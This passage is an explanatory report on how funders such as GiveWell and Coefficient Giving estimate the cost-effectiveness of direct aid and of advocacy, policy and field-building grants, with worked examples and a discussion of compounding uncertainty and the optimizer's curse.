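# Estimating the value of advocacy, policy work and field-building: why cost-effectiveness figures are hard to produce, and what can be used instead

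## What is a cost-effectiveness estimate, and when is an impact indirect?

A cost-effectiveness estimate is an estimate of how much good a sum of money does, in a unit such as dollars per death averted. Health ministries, aid agencies and foundations use these figures to choose between programmes. The figures are easiest to produce for programmes that give people something, such as a vaccine, a mosquito net or cash. They are much harder to produce for work that aims to change what governments, companies, researchers or other donors do, which receives a good deal of charitable and public money. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving publish their calculations in unusual detail. GiveWell researches charities and directs donors' money to the programmes it finds most cost-effective. Coefficient Giving is a large American funder that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

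Cost-benefit analysis differs from a cost-effectiveness estimate by putting the benefits into money as well. A flood wall that costs $2 million and prevents $5 million of damage has a net benefit of $3 million. An estimate in "dollars per death averted" doesn't require putting a price on a death, but it can be used only to compare two malaria programmes, for example, and not a malaria programme with a job-training scheme.

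Because programmes can fail, analysts estimate expected value by multiplying the size of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. In an example from Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness*, a 10% chance of a return of 30,000 times the cost has the same expected value as a near-certain return of 3,000 times. The riskier grant achieves nothing nine times out of ten, so one failure is weak evidence that the funder chose badly.

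Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the activity. For example, GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) summarises a $276 million grant for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The grant pays for 92 million nets, but GiveWell counts only about 46 million as additional. Without the grant, the Global Fund, a large international funder of malaria programmes, would have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets. With the grant, it can spend that sum on delivery alone. Dividing the grant by all 92 million nets gives a cost of $3 per net, while dividing it by only the additional nets gives $6.

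Additionality is the degree to which something would not have happened anyway. For these nets, it is about half. Funding displacement occurs when one funder's grant changes where other funders give. GiveWell does not know whether such a large grant will lead other funders to spend less on malaria in the country.

A theory of change is the stated chain of steps by which an activity is supposed to lead to a benefit. The chain for bed nets is short. A charity buys the nets, local teams deliver them, families sleep under them, mosquitoes infect fewer people, and fewer children die. An analyst can attach a number to each step and multiply the numbers together.

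### A direct case: mosquito nets

Direct impact is the benefit a programme itself delivers to people or animals. In July 2026, GiveWell (2026) published its full calculation for one such programme, a mosquito-net campaign in Ituri, a province in the north-east of the Congo, funded by a $9.6 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation. In the table, each input's range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so GiveWell's staff think there is a 50% chance that the true value lies within it. The last column shows the range of final results if only that input varies. The result is a multiple of GiveWell's benchmark, the good done by giving the same money as cash to very poor people. GiveWell's best guess for Ituri is 16 times the benchmark.

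| Input | Best guess | Range | Final result across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per child under five reached | $24 | $18 to $30 | 21 to 13 times |
| Children under five reached | 400,000 | | |
| Share who would have slept under a net anyway | 24% | 15% to 32% | 18 to 14 times |
| Additional children covered | 300,000 | | |
| Years of protection | 1.5 | 1.0 to 1.9 | 11 to 21 times |
| Yearly death rate from malaria, under-fives | 1.1% | 0.44% to 1.8% | 6 to 25 times |
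| Reduction in malaria deaths | 50% | 40% to 60% | 13 to 19 times |
| Deaths averted, under-fives | 2,500 | | |

Multiplying 300,000 children × 1.5 years × 1.1% × 50% gives about 2,500 deaths averted, or one for every 120 additional children covered, at roughly $3,800 per death averted. After further adjustments, GiveWell arrives at $3,700 per life saved. Its estimate for the larger Congo grant is similar. GiveWell expects that grant to avert 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 and nearly 700 additional nets per death averted.

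A bed net costs a few dollars, but saving a life with nets costs thousands. Part of the difference arises because some nets go unused and only some of the people under nets are young children. In the Ugandan example in GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), a net cost $4.25 to deliver, people used 63% of the nets, each net covered 1.8 people and 17% of the population was under five. The cost per young child under a net was therefore about $22. The rest of the difference arises because most children in a malarial area would have survived the year without a net.

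Of the inputs, the effect of nets on malaria has the best evidence. GiveWell takes it from a pooled analysis of randomised trials, in which distributing nets cut malaria cases by 45%. It then adjusts this figure for mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide and applies the result to deaths. GiveWell estimates how long a net lasts from field studies and household surveys. Its *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that more than 80% of children under one slept under a net in the months after a campaign, about 50% two years later and about 20% after three years.

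The death rate is a weaker input, and the table shows that it affects the result more than any other. It comes from statistical models based on few measured malaria deaths. For each death that malaria causes directly, GiveWell adds 0.57 indirect deaths. In 2023 it added 0.75, which it called a highly uncertain best guess. Some inputs are purely judgment. For Ituri, GiveWell put the chance that another funder would have stepped in at 5% and took off 25% for factors specific to the charity. About a fifth of the modelled benefit comes from the children earning more as adults, for which the evidence is thin.

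GiveWell has tried to check the model against survey data. According to GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"*, a 2023–24 survey showed that mortality was 1.3 percentage points (16%) lower among children born in the year after a net campaign. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.8 points lower to 0.3 points higher, so that comparison alone does not rule out zero effect, but combining the post-campaign birth years gave a clearer result. The difference is about the size the model implies. GiveWell still calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough", even though the programme is backed by randomised trials, hundreds of thousands of household visits and a survey check that broadly agrees with the model.

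The average cost of a result can differ from the cost of the next one. GiveWell (2021) gives an invented example in which the first $1 million spent on malaria nets goes to the worst-affected areas and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 per life. The next $2 million goes to areas where malaria is rarer and saves 250 lives, at $8,000 per life. The average is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000.

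### Putting health and income in one unit

Coefficient Giving needs a common unit to compare different kinds of benefit, such as 100,000 people earning 10% more for a year and 1,000 fewer cases of tuberculosis. For health, it starts from the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to death or illness. An early death counts for the years the person would have lived, and an illness counts for its length multiplied by a severity weight. Late-stage cancers have weights of around 50%, so two years of such an illness add up to one DALY. A mild cold has a weight of 0.6%.

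For income the unit is the Coefficient Giving dollar, the value of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The formula, from Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, is:

value = $50,000 × ln(new income ÷ old income)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which makes equal percentage gains count equally whoever receives them. A dollar given to someone with an income of $500 a year is worth about 100 Coefficient Giving dollars. Raising anyone's income by 1% for one year is worth about 500 Coefficient Giving dollars, and doubling it for a year is worth about 35,000. Hickman points to surveys in which people's reported wellbeing rises roughly in line with the logarithm of their income.

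The last step is to set an exchange rate between health and income. Most studies find that people would give up between six months' and ten years' income for one more year of life. Hickman reports that the funder settled on the equivalent of three years of doubled income, or about 100,000 Coefficient Giving dollars per healthy year. The raise in the opening question is worth about 477 million of these dollars, so at this rate preventing the tuberculosis is the better choice only if each case avoided saves more than 4.8 healthy years. The answer depends heavily on the rate, though. The studies' estimates range from $25,000 to $500,000 per healthy year at the reference income, and a funder who picked a figure near either end would often reverse the ranking of a health grant and an income grant.

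Once everything is in one unit, the funder adds up the expected benefits of a grant and divides by its cost. The result is called the social return on investment, and the rough model that produces it is called a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Staff compare the return with a bar, the lowest expected return at which the funder will make a grant. For some years the bar was around 2,000, or a healthy year for every $50. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced that the funder had halved the bar in July 2026, mainly because it expected much more money to be available in future. A grant now needs to buy a healthy year for $100. A grant can therefore move from below the bar to above it without any change to the programme.

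GiveWell measures cost-effectiveness in multiples of its cash benchmark, and its bar has been 6 times that benchmark since May 2026. Coefficient Giving estimates that its own bar of 1,000 corresponds to roughly 4.5 on GiveWell's scale.

### When the benefit depends on what others do

Indirect impact is benefit that arises only because other actors change what they do. It takes three main forms.

Advocacy is work to persuade governments, companies or the public to adopt a policy or practice, such as a health charity's campaign for a higher tobacco tax. Policy work, in the narrower sense, helps officials design a policy or carry it out. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes one example, a $7.8 million grant to extend technical assistance to two more Indian states, where the grantee helps the government improve its programme of iron supplements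 for children. GiveWell expects coverage to rise by about 7 percentage points among tens of millions of children.

Field-building is work to increase the number, skill or organisation of people working on a problem. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving offered between $200,000 and $50 million or more per fund to start or expand philanthropic funds for neglected health problems. Each fund would have one manager accountable for progress on its problem. Coefficient Giving explained in *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) that it would favour funds able to absorb $100 million or more from other donors. Patients benefit only after those donors give and somebody spends the money well.

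Direct and indirect impact differ only in degree, according to how much of the causal chain other people control. GiveWell's *Public Health Regulation Update* groups technical assistance to governments with the direct delivery of goods, and uses "highly leveraged" for work that influences high-level decisions. Even the net campaigns depend on the Global Fund to pay for much of the delivery.

Indirect work is appealing because a small budget may redirect a much larger one. Suppose that a $1 million campaign has a one-in-ten chance of redirecting 1% of a $2 billion health budget for five years. Success would redirect $100 million, so the expected amount is $10 million, ten times what the campaign spent. The benefit is whatever extra good that money does compared with its previous use. A policy change may also last without continued funding from donors. Giving What We Can's *Health policy* contrasts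 tobacco taxes with mosquito nets, which need a constant stream of donations.

GiveWell focused on direct delivery before it considered policy work. By 2018 it had found several charities that it rated at 4 to 10 times the value of cash transfers, and it wondered whether anything could do much better. GiveWell's *Considering policy advocacy organizations*, a post about a grant to a group that seeks bans on the pesticides most often used in suicides, named policy advocacy as one of its best guesses. Besides the leverage, the post noted that a policy may stay in place for years and that only governments can use some measures, such as taxes. In February 2019 GiveWell announced a wider search that included tobacco control, lead paint, road safety and air pollution. It began with public health regulations because these were "still fairly defined interventions", as its analyst James Snowden said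 in Devex's *GiveWell is exploring giving opportunities that are more difficult to measure*.

The 2018 post also listed four difficulties. GiveWell expected the evidence to be weaker, often a trend over time in a country that changed its law, which something else may explain. It also expected difficulty in working out who caused a policy change, because several groups usually push for the same change and policymakers have their own reasons for making it. The legislation might not pass at all, in which case it would protect nobody, whereas even a badly run net campaign protects some children. Regulation can also have side effects, such as lower harvests after a pesticide ban.

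A 2025 comparison gives some idea of how much these difficulties affect the estimates. Researchers at GiveWell and Coefficient Giving each estimated the value of a sample of both funders' grants. Coefficient Giving's estimates were 1.11 times GiveWell's for GiveWell's grants, which mostly fund direct services, but roughly three times GiveWell's for Coefficient Giving's grants, many of which fund policy work and research. In a similar exercise in 2022, the ratio for Coefficient Giving's grants was 1.27. The two exercises involved different researchers and different sets of grants, so it is hard to tell why the ratio rose. Coefficient Giving suggests that GiveWell may be more sceptical about how often policy grants succeed and how long their effects last.

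## How do funders put a number on an indirect grant?

How often a policy grant succeeds and how long its effects last are both explicit inputs in the formula that Coefficient Giving uses for its health and income grants. Hickman gives the simplified form:

return = benefits per year × years of benefit × chance of success ÷ cost

The return is the benefit in Coefficient Giving dollars divided by the cost in ordinary dollars. Suppose a $1 million campaign has a 20% chance of winning a new air-pollution rule, and the rule would be worth 2 billion Coefficient Giving dollars a year for five years. The return is 2 billion × 5 × 20% ÷ 1 million, or 2,000. The campaign would have just met the funder's old bar of around 2,000, and its return is twice the present bar of 1,000.

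Staff calculate the benefits per year by multiplying the number of people who benefit by the average yearly value to each. Some benefits, such as an earlier trial for accused people, are neither health nor income. For these, staff use the value of a health or income benefit that they think the recipients would value about as much.

To estimate a grant's chance of success, some of the funder's programmes start from a base rate, which is how often similar projects have succeeded before. Hickman gives the example of a 50% chance that a drug in a Phase 1 trial, the earliest kind of trial in people, goes on to Phase 2. Staff then adjust the base rate for the particular grant. For policy grants, Coefficient Giving describes both the success rates and how long the effects last as judgment calls. Staff also record predictions about their grants so they can later compare their probabilities with what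 happened.

### How many years count?

Hickman describes two ways to set the years of benefit. One is persistence, which is how long a temporary benefit lasts. For example, a new government may repeal a policy after the next election or leave it out of the next budget. Staff ask similar questions about how long migrants stay in a new country and how long people keep a job that a grant helped them find.

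Other benefits have no natural end. Doctors can keep using a vaccine indefinitely, for example. For these, Hickman assumes that the benefit would have arrived eventually without the grant, and counts only the years by which the grant brought it forward. Suppose a campaign leads a country to ban lead paint in 2027, and the country would otherwise have banned it in 2032. Hickman would credit the campaign with five years of benefit, even if the ban stays in force for fifty.

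Five years is also the funder's default speed-up. Staff use a shorter one in busy fields, where somebody else would probably have done the work soon, and a longer one in neglected fields. In an article published before it was renamed, Open Philanthropy wrote that most of its estimates for research and development assume between two and seven years, and that the exact number is "highly debatable". Doubling the speed-up doubles the return, but the speed-up is hard to check even afterwards because nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant.

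A grant described in Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) shows how much an estimate can change for this reason. The grant paid for a trial of atorvastatin, a cheap cholesterol drug, as an extra treatment for tuberculosis. Staff estimated that a successful drug would prevent about 19,900 deaths a year, a benefit they valued at 54 billion Coefficient Giving dollars. They assumed that the grant would bring this benefit forward by one year, with a 40% chance of success and a total cost of $7 million, most of it for later trials and rollout. That gave a return of about 3,000 Coefficient Giving dollars per dollar of cost.

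More than a year later, staff knew more about the field and would have chosen different inputs. They now thought the speed-up was closer to three years, because the researcher had few other sources of money. They lowered the chance of success to about 30%. They also thought wide use of the drug might take 18 years instead of 8, by which time fewer people would have tuberculosis. Coefficient Giving reports only that the return would go up. If cases keep falling by 2% a year, as the original estimate assumed, the three changes together raise the return by a little over 80%, because the longer speed-up triples the benefit and outweighs the other two changes.

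### Working through one grant: a lead-paint scanner

The article's closest example to policy work is a grant of about $350,000 for a handheld X-ray scanner that detects lead in paint. Existing tests need costly equipment and skilled staff. The grantee, which Coefficient Giving does not name, would test 200 to 300 painted samples with both the scanner and laboratory methods, write a standard procedure for using the scanner, and train people in one national government.

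This work is meant to reduce children's lead intake indirectly. The theory of change is that a recognised body publishes the scanner procedure as a reference method, regulators in several countries adopt it, and they use it to find paint that breaks the rules and force it off the market. The grantee controls the quality of the testing but has little control over whether these steps happen.

Staff began with the size of the whole problem. They took 117 million babies in low- and middle-income countries, 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and a value of 3,900 Coefficient Giving dollars for each microgram per decilitre in one child. Multiplying the three gives a burden of about 2.28 trillion Coefficient Giving dollars for each year's births. They then worked out how much of this the grant would remove:

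| Step | Best guess | Running result, in Coefficient Giving dollars | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total lead burden | | 2.28 trillion | Data, plus the funder's exchange rate between health and income |
| Share of lead exposure that comes from paint | 5% | 114 billion | Limited data |
| Share of the burden in countries that adopt the scanner | 20% | 22.8 billion | Judgment |
| Reduction in leaded paint in those countries | 32% | 7.3 billion | Judgment |
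| Chance that the procedure becomes a reference method | 50% | 3.65 billion | Judgment |
| Credit for developing the method | 10% | 365 million | Judgment |
| Speed-up | 8 years | 2.9 billion | Judgment |
| Funder's share of that credit | 80% | 2.3 billion | Judgment |
| Cost of the project | $350,000 | Return of about 6,700 | Budget |

Multiplying the four percentages, from the paint share to the chance of validation, gives 0.16%, so staff expected the scanner to remove about 1/600 of the lead burden. The unrounded return is 6,675, but Coefficient Giving rounds the intermediate figures and reports about 6,500. It estimates the benefit at about 23,000 healthy years, or $15 per healthy year, compared with about $50 at the old bar.

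Staff reached the 32% reduction by adding two estimates. They assumed that licensed manufacturers account for 60% of the leaded paint and that scanning would cut this part by 20%, which removes 12% of the total. They assumed that small, unlicensed producers make the other 40% and that scanning would cut this part by half, which removes another 20%. Most of the expected reduction therefore comes from producers who already operate outside the rules. It isn't obvious that a better test would affect them more than it affects licensed firms, and the example includes no evidence that it would.

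Researchers can measure births and blood lead, and the value of 3,900 per microgram is based on evidence about how childhood lead affects later income and health. These inputs give the size of the problem, but the share that comes from paint is harder to establish. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that helped the charity Pure Earth with a model of lead sources, reports that "major data and knowledge gaps" limit the model's use. One of the model's main inputs is a survey of 5,000 consumer products in 25 countries, which was not nationally representative.

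The rest of the calculation depends almost entirely on judgment. Coefficient Giving calls the 10% credit and the eight-year speed-up "important but speculative assumptions". The remaining 90% goes to the regulators who use the method, the advocates who press for it and others. Eight years is longer than the funder's default and outside its usual range for research and development.

Coefficient Giving doesn't explain the 80%. If it is the share of the $350,000 that the funder paid, dividing by the full $350,000 applies the discount twice, and the return should be about 8,300. The estimate leaves out the money that governments and donors would save on testing, because staff thought it was small compared with the health gains.

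### How much do the judgments matter?

For seven of the inputs, the funder gave a range that its investigator found plausible. Coefficient Giving notes that moving any one input to the pessimistic end of its range still leaves the return above the old bar. Elsewhere, it says that staff calculated a range of outcomes for the scanner, but it published only the best guess. The table below therefore shows this report's calculations, not the funder's. They repeat the funder's multiplication using its own ranges for six of these inputs, changing one at a time and then, in the last row, all six together. The seventh input, the 60/40 split of the paint market, stays fixed because changing it has little effect. Moving the licensed producers' share from 40% to 80%, the funder's full range, lowers the return only from 7,900 to 5,400. The speed-up, the funder's share, the total burden and the cost also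 stay fixed.

| Input | Best guess | Range | Return at the pessimistic end | Return at the optimistic end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of becoming a reference method | 50% | 40% to 75% | 5,300 | 10,000 |
| Share of lead exposure from paint | 5% | 5% to 20% | 6,700 | 27,000 |
| Share of the burden in adopting countries | 20% | 10% to 40% | 3,300 | 13,000 |
| Cut in licensed producers' leaded paint | 20% | 10% to 30% | 5,400 | 7,900 |
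| Cut in unlicensed producers' leaded paint | 50% | 25% to 90% | 4,600 | 10,000 |
| Credit for developing the method | 10% | 5% to 20% | 3,300 | 13,000 |
| All six together | | | 670 | 270,000 |

The arithmetic for the pessimistic case is:

40% × 5% × 10% × (60% × 10% + 40% × 25%) = 0.032% of the burden, or 730 million

730 million × 5% credit × 8 years × 80% ÷ $350,000 = about 670

For the optimistic case it is:

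75% × 20% × 40% × (60% × 30% + 40% × 90%) = 3.24% of the burden, or 73.9 billion

73.9 billion × 20% credit × 8 years × 80% ÷ $350,000 = about 270,000

The optimistic result is about 400 times the pessimistic one. A return of 670 is below both the bar that applied when staff assessed the grant and Coefficient Giving's current bar.

Both ends of the range are unlikely if the inputs are independent, since all six would have to err in the same direction. But two pessimistic inputs are enough to put the grant below the old bar. If countries with only 10% of the burden adopt the scanner and its developers deserve only 5% of the credit, the return is about 1,700, even with every other input at its best guess. Falling below the present bar would take at least four pessimistic inputs. The inputs may also be related, because a government that is slow to adopt a new test may well be weak at enforcing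 its paint rules too.

The funder tests single inputs only if they have a published range, and the speed-up has none. The return would be about 4,200 with the default speed-up of five years, and about 1,700 with two years, the low end of what the funder usually assumes for research. This judgment alone could therefore put the grant below the old bar. The return could also be lower than 670, because the grant achieves nothing if the method is published and no regulator uses it.

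None of this means that 6,500 is too high. Staff set the share of exposure from paint at the very bottom of its range, and most of the other ranges extend further above the best guess than below it. Setting all six inputs to the midpoints of their ranges gives a return of about 33,000, five times the published figure. The paint share alone accounts for about half of that increase in proportional terms. Using the same spreadsheet, someone who doubts the speed-up could conclude that the published figure is too high, while someone who thinks that paint causes 12% of lead exposure could conclude that it is too low.

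### Estimating from a track record

Funders can estimate the value of some indirect grants from past results. Coefficient Giving describes a small organisation that raises money for the charities GiveWell recommends. Over about two and a half years, the organisation spent roughly $300,000 and raised roughly $800,000. In a survey of its donors, 15% of the money came from people who had already come across the idea of giving to highly effective charities, so staff subtracted that share. The result is $800,000 × 85% ÷ $300,000, or $2.27 raised for every dollar spent.

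This estimate has far fewer steps than the one for the scanner, and an accountant could check two of its three inputs. The 15% is the weak point, because people who had never heard of effective giving might still have found GiveWell later, and some who had heard of it might not have given without a reminder.

The bar for such fundraising grants is $2 raised for each dollar spent, although anything above $1 might look like a gain. Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for the higher bar. Other groups may have influenced the same donors, and the calculation assumes that the money would otherwise have gone to no charity at all. With a bar close to $1, a small error could also mean that the funder had spent $1 to raise 90 cents. The organisation clears the $2 bar narrowly, and would miss it if the right deduction were more than 25% instead of 15%.

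### What the funder uses the estimates for

Coefficient Giving uses these models to compare grants with one another and with the bar. Staff settle on a single best guess for every large grant, even when they have run several versions with different assumptions. Hickman explains that this lets the funder compare returns between programme areas. Coefficient Giving says that nobody should take the estimates literally and that the margin of error is substantial. It also reports that GiveWell puts less weight on such comparisons, because estimates for speculative work depend so heavily on uncertain assumptions. The scanner example supports GiveWell's caution, since a funder choosing between the scanner and a grant with an estimated return of 5,000 would learn little from the difference between the two estimates.

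The models are more useful for finding the inputs that deserve further research. Open Philanthropy described a key purpose of the exercise as working out what would have to be true for a grant to reach the bar. For the scanner, staff could ask regulators whether they would use the method, and ask other developers of paint tests how soon they expect to have something similar. More precise figures for births or blood lead levels would be unlikely to change the decision.

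Staff also weigh factors outside the model, such as the quality of the grantee's leadership, the grantee's track record and what the funder might learn from the grant. When a grant is very small or hard to model, Coefficient Giving sometimes skips the full calculation and relies on these factors instead.

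## Why does uncertainty grow when the effect runs through other people?

None of the six inputs tested for the lead-paint scanner varied by more than a factor of four, but together they changed its estimated return by a factor of about 400. Uncertainties often compound this way in estimates of indirect impact, because these estimates multiply many numbers that depend on other people's decisions.

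### Multiplying uncertain steps

Suppose a grant's benefit is the product of six factors. For each factor, the analyst is 90% confident that the true value lies between a third of the best guess and three times the best guess. If all six guesses are three times too low, the true benefit is 729 (3⁶) times the estimate. This is very unlikely if the errors are independent, meaning that the error in one factor doesn't help predict the errors in the others. Some guesses will then be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel.

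Logarithms show how much they cancel. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and when independent quantities add up, so do their variances. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.)

variance of log(benefit) = variance of log(factor 1) + … + variance of log(factor 6)

The standard deviation of the total is therefore √6, or about 2.45, times that of a single factor. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the 90% interval widens in the same proportion on the logarithmic scale, so a factor of 3 either way becomes a factor of 3^2.45, or about 15, either way.

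| Steps, each uncertain by a factor of 3 either way | Combined factor either way, independent errors | Combined factor either way, errors that move together | Mean ÷ median, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 9 | 81 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 15 | 729 | 3.8 |

Most real chains fall somewhere between the two middle columns, because their inputs are often related, as the scanner's may be.

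The last column matters because "best guess" can mean either the median or the mean. Here it means the median, which is as likely to be too high as too low. The expected value is the mean, which is higher because the benefit can be 15 or more times the median but can't fall below zero. For this kind of distribution, the mean is the median multiplied by e to the power of half the variance of the benefit's natural logarithm. With six independent steps, the mean is about 3.8 times the median, and the true benefit is below the mean about four times out of five. Two analysts who agree on every input could therefore publish figures that differ almost fourfold if one multiplies the medians and the other calculates the mean.

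Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has applied this reasoning to climate policy. In *How We Think about Expected Impact in Climate Philanthropy*, Ackva, Phelan and colleagues (2023) divide an advocacy grant they call typical into four steps. The chance that nobody else would have funded the work might be 20% or 60%, a threefold range. They put the uncertainty about how far the work changes policy at tenfold or more, and add a factor of ten each for whether the policy achieves its aims at home and whether it has global or long-term effects. Multiplying the four ranges gives a 3,000-fold range.

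The figure of 3,000 is the ratio between the best case and the worst case. But Ackva and colleagues also describe the four uncertainties as independent, in which case the extremes rarely coincide. If each range is, say, a 90% interval, adding the variances gives a combined 90% interval whose top is only about 60 times its bottom. To reach 3,000 with independent errors, each of the last three steps would have to be uncertain by a factor of about 100. Ackva and colleagues do say that the range for advocacy is "probably significantly larger" than tenfold, so 60 may be too low. Even a 60-fold range makes it hard to apply a bar, because a grant with an estimated return of twice the bar could have a true return anywhere from a quarter of the bar to 16 times it.

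### Thresholds and delays

Winning half the votes a law needs usually achieves nothing, whereas handing out half as many mosquito nets still protects roughly half as many children. Suppose a bill needs 50 votes, and a campaign will win over three legislators. The campaign changes the result only if the bill would otherwise get 47, 48 or 49 votes. If every total from 35 to 64 is equally likely, the chance of this is 3 in 30. On average, one such campaign in ten would cause the law to pass, and the other nine would change nothing.

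The estimate is also very sensitive to the political forecast. An analyst who expects between 44 and 53 votes would put the campaign's chance of making the difference at 30%, while one who expects 46 at most would put it at zero. Ackva and colleagues give the example of the Inflation Reduction Act, a large American climate and energy law that was able to pass in 2022 because Senator Joe Manchin supported it. Estimates of a climate grant's value could be very different before and after his decision.

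Thresholds can also work in a grant's favour. Ackva and colleagues think the potential for unusually large impact comes from small changes that set off self-reinforcing processes. In their main example, solar power, subsidies in the early 2000s looked like one of the most expensive ways to cut emissions, but they helped make panels cheap enough to spread around the world. By their account, more than 95% of the emissions benefit of cheaper solar power will occur outside Germany, the country that did most to make it cheap. An analyst who counted only the emissions avoided in Germany during the first few years would have missed almost all of the effect. However, they chose this example with hindsight, and anyone judging a subsidy today has to allow for the technologies that never become cheap.

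Long delays make small errors larger. If there is a 5% chance each year that a new government repeals a policy or a better technology makes it irrelevant, the policy has a 90% chance of still mattering after two years, compared with 81% if the yearly chance is 10%. After twenty years, the figures are 36% and 12%. An analyst who can't tell 5% from 10% is therefore uncertain by a factor of about three about a benefit that arrives in twenty years, even if everything else in the estimate is right.

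### Few cases to learn from

A funder unsure whether a malaria programme works can pay for a randomised trial and wait for the result. Ackva and colleagues argue that climate funders can't do this, because their main uncertainties are about how policies, institutions and technologies will change over decades, and these won't be resolved in time to inform the grant.

Past campaigns are a poor substitute for trials because there are few of them and most fail. Suppose a funder has watched ten similar campaigns fail. Ten failures out of ten would happen 35% of the time if each campaign had a 10% chance of success, and 60% of the time if each had a 5% chance. The result favours the lower figure only slightly, but choosing that figure would halve the estimated value of the next campaign. In practice, the campaigns would also have taken place in different countries and under different governments.

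Successes can be hard to count too. According to Ackva and colleagues, the most successful advocacy often consists of developing an idea that policymakers then adopt as their own, leaving no public record of where it came from. A funder who relies on public records would therefore underestimate how often advocacy works, while one who relies on charities' own accounts might overestimate it.

### Opponents and possible harm

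Political opponents can respond to an advocacy campaign by raising money to oppose it. Mosquitoes evolve resistance to insecticide, but they don't respond strategically to a net campaign. Saulius Šimčikas (2019), in *List of ways in which cost-effectiveness estimates can be misleading*, imagines one donor giving $1,000 to a gun-control charity and another giving $1,000 to a gun-rights charity, so that the two gifts may cancel out. He suggests that both donors could do better by agreeing to fund a charity they both value, such as one that fights poverty.

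When opponents respond, the net effect is the difference between two uncertain numbers, and it can be far more uncertain than either. Suppose a referendum campaign wins 100,000 votes and provokes a counter-campaign that wins back 80,000. The net gain is 20,000 votes. If the counter-campaign wins back 90,000 instead, about 12% more, the net gain falls by half. If it wins back 110,000, the original campaign has left its own side 10,000 votes worse off.

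An estimate that only multiplies positive numbers can't show a negative effect, because its result is always above zero. The philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of Giving What We Can, made a related point in a comment on GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). The post suggested that the cost-effectiveness of charities could be modelled with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm follows a bell curve. Ord replied that this fails at the lower end because some health programmes have negative effects overall.

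Direct programmes can also do harm through other people. Šimčikas gives the example of clothes sent to Africa, which can put local textile workers out of a job. He also notes that a charity with excellent results may do harm overall if it hires people who would have achieved more elsewhere. This risk is especially relevant to field-building, which often involves persuading talented people to change jobs.

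Uncertainty about whether a grant does good or harm affects its expected value differently from uncertainty about how large the effect is. Suppose a campaign will shift policy by 100 units, and the funder is 60% confident that the shift is for the better. The expected value is 60 − 40, or 20 units. At 55% confidence it is 10 units, and at 45% it is minus 10. A campaign ten times as large multiplies each figure by ten, so scale makes a grant more valuable only if the funder is right about the direction.

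### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Funders assess many possible grants and pay for those that look best. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this makes the estimates for the chosen options too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. In Šimčikas's example, someone weighs ten identical objects on a very inaccurate set of scales, and the object with the highest reading is the one whose weight the scales overstated most.

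In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so somebody who trusts it can expect to be disappointed by that amount. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.54, and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

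The disappointment grows with the number of options, and with thirty equally good options it is about two standard deviations. Suppose a funder estimates the value of each grant with the six-step chain described above and picks the one that looks best. The winner's estimate will typically be about 4 times too high if there are three equally good grants to choose from, and about 28 times too high if there are thirty.

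Andrew Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is excessive optimism about the chosen option, and does not mean that the choice was bad. This holds if all the estimates are equally unreliable, because the option with the highest estimate is then still the best bet, but it can fail when some estimates are much rougher than others. Suppose there are fifteen well-studied grants whose estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 1.6, and fifteen speculative grants whose estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 10. If all thirty are equally good, the highest estimate will be about twice the true value in the well-studied group and about 50 times the true value in the speculative group. A funder who ranks them together will nearly always pick a speculative grant.

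Researchers at Meta found the same problem in randomised experiments on the company's products. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that when a company launches the changes that did best in testing, the tests often overstate the benefits. A funder who sets a bar for grants faces much the same problem, because grants with overestimated returns are more likely to clear it. Consistent with this, GiveWell wrote in its 2011 post that the more it investigated a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found.

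### Shrinking an estimate toward a prior

Smith and Winkler proposed correcting estimates with a prior, which is what one would expect of an option before seeing its estimate. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued for the same approach in the 2011 post. He objected to donors who calculated an expected value from rough guesses and treated it as the true value whenever the guesses seemed as likely to be too high as too low. This gives a wild guess as much weight as a careful measurement.

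Karnofsky compares two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and the other with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. BeerAdvocate, a beer-ranking site, adjusted for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. Under that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

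Cost-effectiveness estimates don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky uses the estimate's margin of error instead. If the prior and the error both follow normal distributions, the formula is:

adjusted estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

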